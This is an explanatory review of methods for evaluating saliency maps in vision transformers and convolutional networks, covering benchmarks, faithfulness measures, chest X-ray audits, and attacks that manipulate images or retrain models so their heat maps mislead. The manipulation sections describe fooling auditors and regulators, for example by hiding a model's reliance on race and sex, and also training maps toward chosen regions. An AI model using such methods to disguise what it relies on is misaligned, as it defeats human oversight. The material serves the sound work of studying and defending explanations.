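A researcher can remove part of a synthetic image without leaving a hole. FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, consists of artificial birds assembled from five kinds of part: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Each of the 50 classes is a particular combination of these parts. If the researcher removes the beak, the software redraws the scene to show whatever was behind it. The researcher can then compare the effect on the class score with the total saliency on the beak. A bird without a beak may still be unlike anything in the training images, so the comparison is most reliable for a network whose training included incomplete birds.

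FunnyBirds therefore takes the correct scores from the network being explained. If the network ignores the feet, the correct score for the feet is zero, even though a person would use them to identify the bird. The tests also check whether the map changes with the chosen class, something rollout maps can't do.

CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek, pairs pictures of simple coloured solids with questions such as what colour the small cube is. The question determines the correct region, which is the area inside the outline of the object asked about. One measure is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the outline. Another, relevance rank accuracy, selects the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the outline contains, and gives the share of them that lie inside it. A network that answers nearly every question correctly presumably uses the right object, but it could also use a shadow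 or reflection just outside the outline, and a faithful map that showed this would score lower.

These tests have rarely been applied to newer transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier benchmarks and lists CLEVR-XAI and Rao and colleagues' grids as covering only convolutional networks. FunnyBirds also covers a standard vision transformer, but none of the three includes designs such as Swin or EfficientViT.

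### The pointing game and object masks

Most papers judge maps against a more easily obtained reference, the boxes or outlines that people have drawn around objects. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-valued point falls on the object.

A random point scores high when objects are large. On the 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues used, the boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. On the base vision transformer, rollout scored 0.64, barely better than chance, while AttnLRP scored 0.83 and Grad-CAM 0.93.

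Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three other networks, Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT, but this test only required the map's highest point to land somewhere in a large central box. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues then measured the share of the map's total score that fell inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM got 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, compared with 0.18 for a uniform map, so 40% to 49% of its score fell outside the object.

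A fixed blob in the middle of the image can do that without using the image's content. In the HiLRP experiments, such a blob got the maximum score in the pointing game. It does much worse in a removal test, where Ayyar and colleagues found that a map of the centre scored low. The blob would also fail the randomisation test, because it stays the same when the model's weights are randomised.

Better outlines and less central objects would solve the problem with the blob, but a faithful map would still score lower whenever the network relied on something other than the object, as with the ping-pong players. The brain tumour experiments by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues show that good placement and faithfulness do not always go together. The table combines their pointing results for three kinds of tumour, weighted by the number of scans.

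| Method | Highest point in tumour | Correlation after scrambling classifier | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 31% | 0.92 | 0.492 | 0.806 |
| HiResCAM | 25% | 0.27 | 0.442 | 0.840 |
| Grad-CAM | 20% | 0.33 | 0.465 | 0.823 |
| Eigen-CAM | 12% | 1.00 | 0.556 | 0.706 |

LayerCAM, which combines feature maps with their positive gradients at each position, is the best of the four at finding the tumour. But it does worse than Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on both removal tests, and its maps hardly change when the classifier is random. It seems to show where the network's features respond strongly, whether or not those features decide the class. On a brain scan, that is often the tumour.

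The size of the target also matters. Pituitary tumours cover 1.4% of the scan on average, slightly less than one cell of the 8 by 8 grid used for the last layer's maps. The highest point of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fell inside them in only 0.7% of scans, about half as often as a random point would. This is mostly a limit of the grid, which a more faithful map could hardly overcome.

Two other kinds of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, are similar in size, but the maps fit them very differently. With Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' own method, the median concentration of score inside the outline was 4.20 times that of a uniform map for meningiomas and only 1.73 times for gliomas. They suggest that the network recognises gliomas partly from swelling and displaced tissue around the tumour, which doctors leave out of the outline. If so, the lower figure reflects a faithful map, but a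 poor map could equally produce it. Altering the tissue around the tumour and recording the prediction could distinguish the two explanations.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, found the same ambiguity when they tested eleven networks, including two vision transformers, on chest X-rays and pet photographs. Some networks classified accurately even though their maps barely overlapped the marked regions. These networks may have relied on something else in the image, but in one dataset the marked region, a collapsed lung, covers only 1.4% of the image, so even a random map would score close to zero. Networks first trained on other images gave maps that depended more on the learned weights but did not consistently overlap better with the marked regions.

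## Whether the tests agree across measures and architectures

Most of the comparisons so far rank a few saliency methods by one or two tests on one or two networks. Anyone who uses a different network or trusts a different test needs to know whether the ranking still holds.

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, ran 13 methods on eight networks. It used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each and always explained the predicted class. ResNet-50 is the only purely convolutional network. The seven transformers are the base vision transformer, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT. The benchmark measures faithfulness, placement on the object, stability under small changes to the image, how concentrated the map is, and computing time.

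### Rankings that change with the network

The table shows placement for some of the methods on four of the networks. The first number is the pointing-game score, which uses boxes around the objects. The second is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline. The benchmark includes this second number only for gradient methods and the Grad-CAM family.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Base vision transformer | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
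|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.94 / – | 0.87 / – | 0.86 / – | 0.90 / – |
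| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 / – | – | – |
| Rollout | – | 0.64 / – | – | – |
| Random | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

Among the 11 methods that run on every network, Grad-CAM ranks first or joint first by the box measure on ResNet-50, the base vision transformer and Swin-B, but last on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM++ falls from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on the base vision transformer, which is below the score for a random point.

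Grad-CAM itself seems to fail on EfficientViT-B2. Reliance on the background can't fully explain its low score, because VarGrad scores 0.92 on the same network, and Grad-CAM also agreed poorly with estimated Shapley values there in the HiLRP experiments. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to EfficientViT's linear attention, which gives every position information from the whole image. They found that the strength of its final features varied about half as much across the image as Swin's. But the eight networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't fully separate the effects of design and size.

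Replacing boxes with exact outlines shrinks Grad-CAM's lead. Nishankar and colleagues call its apparent dominance largely an artefact of the boxes, and point out that VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight networks with outlines. But VarGrad already did so on four with boxes. Grad-CAM's lead over VarGrad disappears on MobileViT-v2 and roughly halves on Swin-B and MaxViT-S, but only falls from 0.17 to 0.16 on the base vision transformer. The outlines mainly show that the other methods, as Grad-CAM does, put at least 40% of their score outside the object.

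Nishankar and colleagues measured how well rankings carry over between networks by computing the rank correlation for every pair. The average correlation for placement in the box was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same ranking in every network. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

They also ran a Friedman test on each measure, which ranks the methods on each network and checks whether some rank consistently higher than others. Its statistic $\chi^2$ converts into the average rank correlation $\bar\rho$ between networks. With $k = 11$ methods and $N = 8$ networks,

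$$\bar\rho = \frac{\chi^2/(k-1) - 1}{N-1}.$$

For placement, $\chi^2$ is 34.6, which gives the same 0.35. Applying the formula to their other results gives the rest of this table.

| Measure | Average rank correlation between networks | Corrected *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the map | 0.74 | below 0.001 |
| Stability | 0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Placement in the box | 0.35 | below 0.001 |
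| Faithfulness Estimate | 0.18 | 0.055 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | −0.02 | 1.0 |

Results for how concentrated a map is carry over well between architectures, but this is partly due to resolution, since LIME scores large blocks of the image on any network. Results for the two measures of faithfulness carry over worst.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, found more agreement than the 2026 benchmark did. They compared 17 methods on 20 measures, none of them placement, and reported that rankings mostly carried over between two convolutional networks and a transformer, except for the Grad-CAM family and relevance propagation. The two studies conflict only partly, because the Grad-CAM family also accounts for the most striking changes in the 2026 benchmark, and Klein and colleagues tested no image networks with linear attention.

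### Stable maps, and methods that run on one transformer

Nishankar and colleagues measured stability by changing each image slightly three times and recording the largest change in the map. On the base vision transformer, rollout had the best score of all 13 methods, at 0.09, compared with 0.93 for AttnLRP and 1.94 for Grad-CAM. But rollout was barely better than a random point for placement. Its maps are stable because they are nearly flat, and a uniform grey map would be perfectly stable for the same reason.

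The stability scores also depend on how the saliency method is implemented. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM on 100 images with a different implementation, its score on the base vision transformer was 0.27 instead of 1.94. Grad-CAM++ was still unstable in the rerun, with a median score of 2.0 and a score of 523 on the worst image. Grad-CAM++ divides by a quantity that can come close to zero, which they think happens more often when every token attends to every other.

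Rollout and AttnLRP have results for only one of the seven transformers. Rollout needs a class token, which the other six lack, and the published AttnLRP software has no rules for their kinds of attention. The rank correlations and Friedman tests require a score on every network, so they exclude both methods. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence on whether attention-based maps keep their rank when the architecture changes.

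Comparing averages over networks would put a method with results only on the base vision transformer at a disadvantage, since plain gradients score 0.65 for placement there and 0.90 on MobileViT-v2. The fair comparison is within the base vision transformer, where AttnLRP ranks fourth of 13 for placement and rollout ties for tenth.

### Faithfulness Correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed the measure now called Faithfulness Correlation. It replaces a random set $S$ of pixels with a baseline value, records the fall in the model's output, and compares that fall with the total saliency of the pixels in $S$. After many sets of the same size, the score is the linear correlation between the two:

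$$\mathrm{FC} = \underset{S}{\mathrm{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\right).$$

Here $a_i$ is the saliency of pixel *i*, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with the pixels in $S$ replaced.

When the three patches that add 4, 2 and 1 to a logit are removed in pairs, the output falls by 6, 5 and 3. A map that scores the patches 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 gives the pairs totals of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.9, which have a correlation of 0.83 with the falls in output. Scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 give a correlation of 1. Deletion and SaCo could not distinguish the two maps, because both rank the patches correctly. Faithfulness Correlation can, because it tests the sizes of the scores, though not their overall scale or any constant added to all of them.

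It barely separated the methods in the 2026 benchmark. Average scores lay between −0.072 and 0.085 across all networks and methods, and the differences between methods were not significant in the Friedman test, even before correction (*p* = 0.57).

The scores were as close to zero on ResNet-50 as on transformers, so transformers' tolerance of masking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When removing pixels hardly changes the output, the saliency totals have little to correlate with. Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer often keeps its prediction when large parts of the image are missing, but that ResNet-50 tolerated missing patches much less well. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the low scores to noise and the settings of the test.

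The settings seem enough to explain most of it. Each run replaced 224 scattered pixels, less than half a percent of the image and about one pixel per patch. A change that small might have little effect on any network, and the pixels were spread almost evenly, so no run removed a whole region. Each image also had only 20 runs. The correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, and the typical standard deviation across images in the benchmark was 0.234, so a single image's score was almost entirely chance.

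Averaging over 1,000 independent images should reduce this noise to about 0.007, so scores as far from zero as 0.085 may reflect a real effect. But a method that scores high on one network doesn't reliably do so on others. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.085 on the smaller EfficientViT and −0.041 on PVT-v2. The Friedman test only detects methods that rank high on most networks, so it can't rule out differences that vary from network to network.

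The benchmark also replaced every saliency score with its absolute value before testing. A pixel that counts against the class then gets a positive score, although removing it raises the output. This lowers the correlation for an accurate signed map, so the test was unfair to signed methods such as integrated gradients and AttnLRP.

### Measures of the same property that don't correlate

In an earlier University of Mons study, *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers* (2023), Stassin, Corduant and colleagues found that Faithfulness Correlation separates methods poorly. They applied 14 measures to saliency maps for the base vision transformer on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the methods' average Faithfulness Correlation scores differed by at most 0.029. The range on the same architecture in the 2026 benchmark was 0.050.

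Six of the 14 measures were of faithfulness, three of stability and three of complexity, and the other two randomise the weights or the class. Stassin and colleagues ranked the methods by each measure and compared the rankings. Only two rankings agreed closely, and they came from measures that take the average and the maximum of the same distances between maps. The six faithfulness measures gave different rankings, as they had in the group's earlier study of convolutional networks. Stassin and colleagues concluded that averaging several measures into one faithfulness score is unfounded.

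The measures did agree that random maps had low faithfulness, so they share some information, though not enough to rank the better methods.

Some of the disagreement may also come from how the study scored the maps. As the study describes them, pixel flipping and selectivity both remove the highest-scoring parts first and compute the area under the curve, yet it treats a large area as good for pixel flipping and bad for selectivity. That would make these two measures appear to disagree when they agree, but it can't explain the disagreement between other pairs of measures.

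Klein and colleagues found similar conflicts on a larger scale, and the worst involved attention maps. On images, someone could promote or dismiss either of two such methods by choosing the test. Rollout ranked second of 17 methods by ROAD and last by Faithfulness Correlation. Chefer and colleagues' relevance method ranked first by ROAD and pixel flipping, 16th by Faithfulness Correlation and last by sufficiency.

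Outside image classification, however, *DocXEval* (2026) compared measures on models that interpret documents and found that Faithfulness Correlation correlated strongly with four others, including a deletion measure. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the rest. Low agreement is therefore not inherent to Faithfulness Correlation, and may depend on what the test removes and how often.

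### Noise, or different properties with one name

Weak correlations between measures can mean that the measures are noisy, or that they measure different things and share only the name "faithfulness". Wu and colleagues faced this ambiguity when SaCo correlated weakly with older measures.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the measures define different quantities. They rewrote eight measures in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good response, and how to combine the results. Deletion tests whether the prediction depends on the highlighted parts, Insertion tests whether those parts are enough to support it, and Faithfulness Correlation tests whether the scores track the changes in output. Nothing in a saliency map indicates which of these claims is intended,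 so Shanklin and colleagues think the choice of measure should depend on what the map is for.

Shanklin and colleagues use "sufficiency" to mean that the selected parts alone preserve the prediction, while Klein and colleagues use it to mean that images with similar saliency maps receive the same label. A method could easily do well on one and badly on the other, even if both were measured correctly.

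But showing that two formulas differ doesn't show that the difference caused the disagreement in a particular experiment. With 20 runs per image, Faithfulness Correlation would have disagreed with almost any other measure. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the explanations can overlap and that some choices, such as the fill for removed pixels, could fall under either. Poolpol and colleagues list the fill, the patch size and the class whose confidence is measured as choices that affect the result.

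Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found signs of both problems in a small convolutional network. They borrowed reliability tests from psychology, including a statistic that is 1 if a measure ranks the saliency methods identically on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. No measure exceeded 0.48, and one that removes single pixels never exceeded 0.18, so noise was a serious problem for individual images. But removing the highest-scoring pixels first and removing the lowest-scoring first gave nearly opposite rankings when averaged over 10,000 images, which should have evened out that kind of noise.

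Repeating each test on the same maps with new random choices would help to separate the two explanations. If two tests have correlations $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ with their own repeats, noise reduces the true correlation between them to roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{11}\, r_{22}}.$$

If repeated runs of one test correlate at 0.2 and repeated runs of the other at 0.8, the two tests would correlate at only 0.4 even if they measured exactly the same property. More runs per image should then raise that correlation. If both tests repeat almost perfectly and still correlate with each other at only 0.2, noise can't explain the disagreement. Nishankar and colleagues leave this kind of experiment, with more runs and different numbers of pixels, to future work.

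A test can give repeatable results and still have a consistent error, for example if black patches damage every image in the same way. A network that adds up a separate contribution from each patch, and is trained with patches missing, would help reveal such errors. Removing a patch from its input changes the logit by the same amount whatever else is missing, so deletion, insertion and Faithfulness Correlation should all give a perfect score to a map of the true contributions. If one of them didn't, the test would be at fault. If they agreed on this network but disagreed on an ordinary one, the likely cause would be interactions between patches, which the tests measure in different ways.

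## Convincing maps that mislead: manipulation, wrong answers and medical images

A saliency method can do well in tests on ordinary images and networks but still mislead its users. Someone may have altered the image or the network to change the map. The map can also be accurate while the prediction is wrong, and the error is easy to miss when the map highlights the right part of the image.

### Small changes to the image

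Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for pairs of images that people can't tell apart and that a network classifies the same way, but whose saliency maps differ greatly. They started with 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They changed each photograph's pixels in up to 300 steps, moving in the direction that altered the map most and keeping every colour value within 8 of the original on a scale of 0 to 255. For each photograph, they chose the version with the most altered map from those that kept the original label.

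One version of the attack lowered the scores of the most salient pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third moved the saliency to a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version shifted the highlights to a cloud above the truck while the network still predicted "trailer truck". The attacks worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of relevance propagation, though integrated gradients was the most robust of the three.

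Maps can be unstable even without an attacker. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each colour value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. That figure overstates the instability, because the top 1,000 are only about 2% of the image and the overall shape of the maps hardly changed.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the whole map in advance. With $h(x)$ the map of image $x$, $g(x)$ the network's outputs and $h^t$ the target map, they searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimised

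$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2.$$

The first term makes the map resemble the target, and the second keeps the outputs close to their original values. They tested this on VGG-16 with 100 images for each of six methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. One photograph of a dog was given the map of a cat. In another image, the map spelled out a message saying it had been manipulated.

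### Why the map moves when the output doesn't

A network with two input pixels can show the effect. Suppose it returns the larger of the two values. For the image (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0). For (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each pixel by 0.01 moves all the saliency from one pixel to the other.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. The images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. In the two-pixel example the surface is a line with a right-angled corner, and crossing the corner turns the gradient by 90 degrees. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values and block negative ones, have a great many such corners. If we replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve whose sharpness is $\beta$, the change in the gradient's direction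 $n$ between two images $p$ and $q$ on the surface has a limit:

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q) \le \beta C\, d(p,q).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface nearby, $d$ is the distance measured along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. Strong curvature makes $\lambda_{\max}$ large and can also make $d$ large, because two nearly identical images can be far apart along a strongly curved surface.

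The bound suggests computing the map with softplus and a low $\beta$ as a remedy, while the original network still makes the predictions. With $\beta = 1$, the gradients in the two-pixel example become (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025), so the map hardly changes. In the experiments, lowering $\beta$ recovered the original maps, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful.

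But the smoothed map is the gradient of a slightly different network, so its stability doesn't show that it is faithful to the original one. Ghorbani and colleagues defend the unsmoothed methods on similar grounds, arguing that a gradient correctly measures the effect of a tiny change at each of the two images and that the network itself is fragile. They are right, but few people who look at a heat map want to know about tiny changes. In the two-pixel example, the scores of 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second make the first look like the only one that matters. Yet setting the first pixel of (1.00, 0.99) to zero lowers the output by only 0.01, while setting both to zero lowers it by 1.00.

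### Retraining the model to change its maps

An attack that alters the image must be repeated for every image. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the network instead. They imagine a developer who discovers that a model for predicting income relies on race and sex. The developer retrains the model to hide this reliance from its maps, without fixing it, and then submits the model to a regulator.

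They started from trained convolutional networks and continued training with a second goal added to the usual one:

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{d}\,\|h_i - m\|^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the map of training image *i*, with *d* scores, and $m$ is a fixed pattern, such as a frame around the edge of the picture. The table shows what happened when they trained Grad-CAM to highlight the frame. They counted a map as fooled if its squared distance from the pattern fell below a threshold of their choosing.

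| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Maps fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

Heo and colleagues measured the share of fooled maps on 10,000 randomly chosen images from the ImageNet validation set, and accuracy on the whole set. Their manipulations each lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. They also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures containing both. With relevance propagation, the swap worked on about 95% of test pictures for VGG19 but on none for DenseNet121.

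*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why good accuracy constrains gradients so little. Realistic images occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel grids. Data can determine a model's outputs on that surface, but not its derivatives in directions that leave the surface. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have equal values in every real photograph. Then the functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $101x_1 - 100x_2$ give the same output on every photograph, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (101, −100).

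A removal test by Heo and colleagues suggests that a regulator who has only the manipulated model could detect its hidden bias, although they think this is impossible. They had retrained DenseNet121 so that Grad-CAM stopped highlighting the pixels it originally scored highest. Removing pixels in the order given by the original map affected the old and new networks almost identically, so the new network still relied on much the same pixels. Removing them in the order given by the new map did less damage than removing random pixels. A regulator could make that last comparison without seeing the original model.

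A determined developer could train against this test too. The developer is free to choose how the model behaves on unrealistic images, such as one with a grey hole, so the regulator would need to replace the removed parts with something realistic. Averaging saliency maps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, also makes manipulation harder. To get convincing false maps from SmoothGrad, Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10% of VGG19's top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right class is among the five highest-scoring.

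These experiments used convolutional networks, but attention can be manipulated in similar ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained text classifiers to keep their predictions while using different attention. Jiang and colleagues moved a vision transformer's attention sinks to patches of their choice by editing a few neurons.

### A smoothing defence for vision transformers

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, proposed a defence and a definition of a faithful transformer. They call a transformer faithful if, for every small change to the image up to a chosen size, at least a set share of the *k* most attended patches stay the same and the predicted probabilities stay within a set distance of the originals.

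Their defence, denoised diffusion smoothing, adds random noise to the image to mask an attacker's changes. A diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from pictures, cleans the image before the transformer processes it. The procedure repeats these steps with fresh noise and combines the results.

Hu and colleagues tested it with a standard attack that changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The attack aims to change the prediction, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues kept the label fixed. If an attack turns "dog" into "sofa", a faithful map should change too, so a large change in the map under this attack isn't necessarily a fault.

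*[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025) repeated the ImageNet experiments. The table gives its results for the base vision transformer. Each figure is the share of pixels correctly assigned to the object or the background when a map is split at its mean value.

| Map | No attack | Attack | Attack with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
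| Raw attention | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Rollout | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Relevance and gradients | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Smoothing recovered more than half of the score lost in the attack for three of the four maps. Grad-CAM's score rose slightly under attack, but these scores measure overlap with the object, not influence on the prediction. When Kurek and colleagues removed pixels from 4,000 images, the methods ranked in roughly the same order as in the original paper, and smoothing helped again.

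The defence is less general than Hu and colleagues suggested. On DeiT it raised the score for relevance and gradients from 0.68 to 0.79, but lowered the score for raw attention from 0.66 to 0.60 and for rollout from 0.68 to 0.67. It also increased the running time for the whole set of images from about one hour to ten.

Most scores in the reproduction were lower than the originals. For example, Grad-CAM's average precision was 0.72, where Hu and colleagues had reported 0.86. Kurek and colleagues also noticed that the original results are strikingly regular. On nearly every measure of overlap, for three transformers and three datasets, each unsmoothed map beats the next by exactly 0.02, and smoothing adds 0.03. They asked for the code behind these results but did not receive it, so the reproduction is the safer guide to the size of the effect.

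They also examined two of Hu and colleagues' theorems and could not verify either as stated. One needed only a strict inequality in place of a weak one. The other gives the amount of noise that guarantees a stable map, and they replaced its proof with their own. The replacement also has a slip, since the proof requires the variance of the noise to exceed two limits, but the theorem as printed requires it to stay below the larger one.

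Kurek and colleagues' most important objection is that the definition describes robustness, not faithfulness. A transformer whose last layer attended to the same 20 patches in every image would meet the first condition. If its predictions were also stable, it would count as faithful under the definition, even though its map would be the same for a dog and a teapot. Rollout's stable but nearly flat maps on the base vision transformer came close to this. Stability is desirable when a change to the image doesn't affect how much the model relies on each region, but a faithful map has to change when that reliance does.

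### The right region and the wrong answer

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can give a wrong answer even when the map highlights the right part of the picture. Attention only controls which content moves to the position where the model writes its answer. If someone asks what number is on a bus, the model can use the right patches and still answer 8 when the number is 3. The map would then highlight the number and make the wrong answer seem well founded.

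Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, built a map for these models that includes the value vectors missing from plain attention. For each word of the answer, the score of image token *p* is

$$c_p = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \alpha_{hp}^{(l)} \left(W_h^{(l)} x_p^{(l-1)}\right)\cdot u,$$

where $\alpha_{hp}^{(l)}$ is the attention weight that head *h* of layer *l* puts on the token, $W_h^{(l)}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, $x_p^{(l-1)}$ is the token's vector from the layer below and $u$ is the vector that turns the final state into that word's logit. The map keeps only the positive scores. It leaves out everything that reaches the answer indirectly, through other tokens or the feed-forward networks.

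They tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, by deleting or inserting the highest-scoring pixels in 1,000 captioned photographs. The table shows the log-likelihood of the model's original output, rescaled so that the intact image gives 100 and a blank image gives 0. TAM is a slower method designed for vision-language models.

| Map | Deletion of 5 / 15 / 30% (lower is better) | Insertion of 5 / 15 / 30% (higher is better) |
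|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 84.4 / 78.9 / 73.5 | −0.1 / −0.1 / 16.0 |
| Rollout | 84.8 / 71.6 / 58.5 | −0.1 / 0.0 / 38.4 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4 / 64.2 / 52.9 | −0.1 / 12.1 / 45.7 |
| TAM | 83.9 / 79.3 / 73.3 | 0.0 / 23.5 / 45.2 |
| Saliency-R1 | 71.0 / 59.5 / 50.3 | 0.1 / 14.4 / 45.2 |

Raw attention does badly here, and rollout does clearly better once the test removes more than a few pixels. Including the values and the chosen word helps more, especially for the highest-ranked pixels. The table has no random baseline. The insertion test starts from a blank image, so the exact gaps may depend on what fills the missing pixels.

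Gong and colleagues then used the map to train a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They had 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image needed for the answer, and they rewarded the model for correct answers and for the share of its saliency inside the box. To include the model's written reasoning, they multiplied the attention between image and reasoning by the attention between reasoning and answer, as in rollout.

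| Model | Map peaks inside the box | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 70.8% |
| After training | 38.6% | 74.4% |

Both columns come from the test set that accompanies the training questions. Before training, the model answered at least 46% of all the questions correctly while its map peaked outside the box. After training, the figure was still at least 36%. These minimums assume that the model was right every time its map peaked inside the box. The peak of the map is therefore a poor check on any single answer, though Gong and colleagues found that answers were generally right more often when the model attended to the right region.

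Adding the saliency reward improved the answers a little. Across nine other benchmarks, the model trained with it scored 1.5% higher on average than one trained the same way without it. Training on the saliency reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, came within 0.6% of the full method.

Like Heo and colleagues' manipulation, this training pushes saliency into a region that a person has chosen. It could therefore have moved the map without changing what the model used. Gong and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they added noise to the marked regions, the trained model lost more accuracy than the original, which suggests that it relied on those regions more. But the deletion and insertion results come from a model without this training, so they can't show that the map stayed equally faithful after being trained to match those regions. Twelve volunteers rated the trained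 model's maps higher, at 4.5 out of 5 against 3.6, but we would expect this whether the improvement was real or cosmetic.

### Chest X-rays

Hospitals face this problem when they inspect heat maps before adopting a model. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) audited the maps that accompany wrong predictions. The study used VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists have drawn boxes around 14 kinds of finding, and kept the boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed. It used integrated gradients to make 1,528 maps for DenseNet-121, ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and the transformer Swin-B.

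Even when the predictions were correct, the maps overlapped little with the boxes. For the best network, about 15% of the saliency fell inside them. This could mean that the networks used other parts of the image, that the boxes were too coarse, or that the maps were noisy.

The maps for wrong predictions were more worrying. When a network named the wrong finding, its saliency was still concentrated on real abnormalities, at 9.8% above the level expected by chance across the three networks combined. A reviewer who saw a highlighted abnormality could easily assume the label was right. Zain and colleagues also divided missed findings into "attentive" misses, where the map still covered the finding, and "blind" misses, where it did not. For Swin-B, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed case of an enlarged heart.

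That last result may partly reflect anatomy. The heart is large and near the middle of every chest X-ray, so a map could cover it even if the network found nothing unusual there. The study also made maps only for the highest-scoring class, so the highlights in an attentive miss may show evidence for a different finding. This rule left out three important conditions altogether, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

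None of this proves that the maps were unfaithful. A network may detect a real shadow on the lung, base its prediction on the shadow and give it the wrong name. A faithful map would then highlight the region a radiologist would choose. DenseNet-121's maps are doubtful for a separate reason, which is that they still had a correlation of 0.51 with the originals after Zain and colleagues randomised the network's weights. The correlations for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and Swin-B were 0.26 and −0.16.

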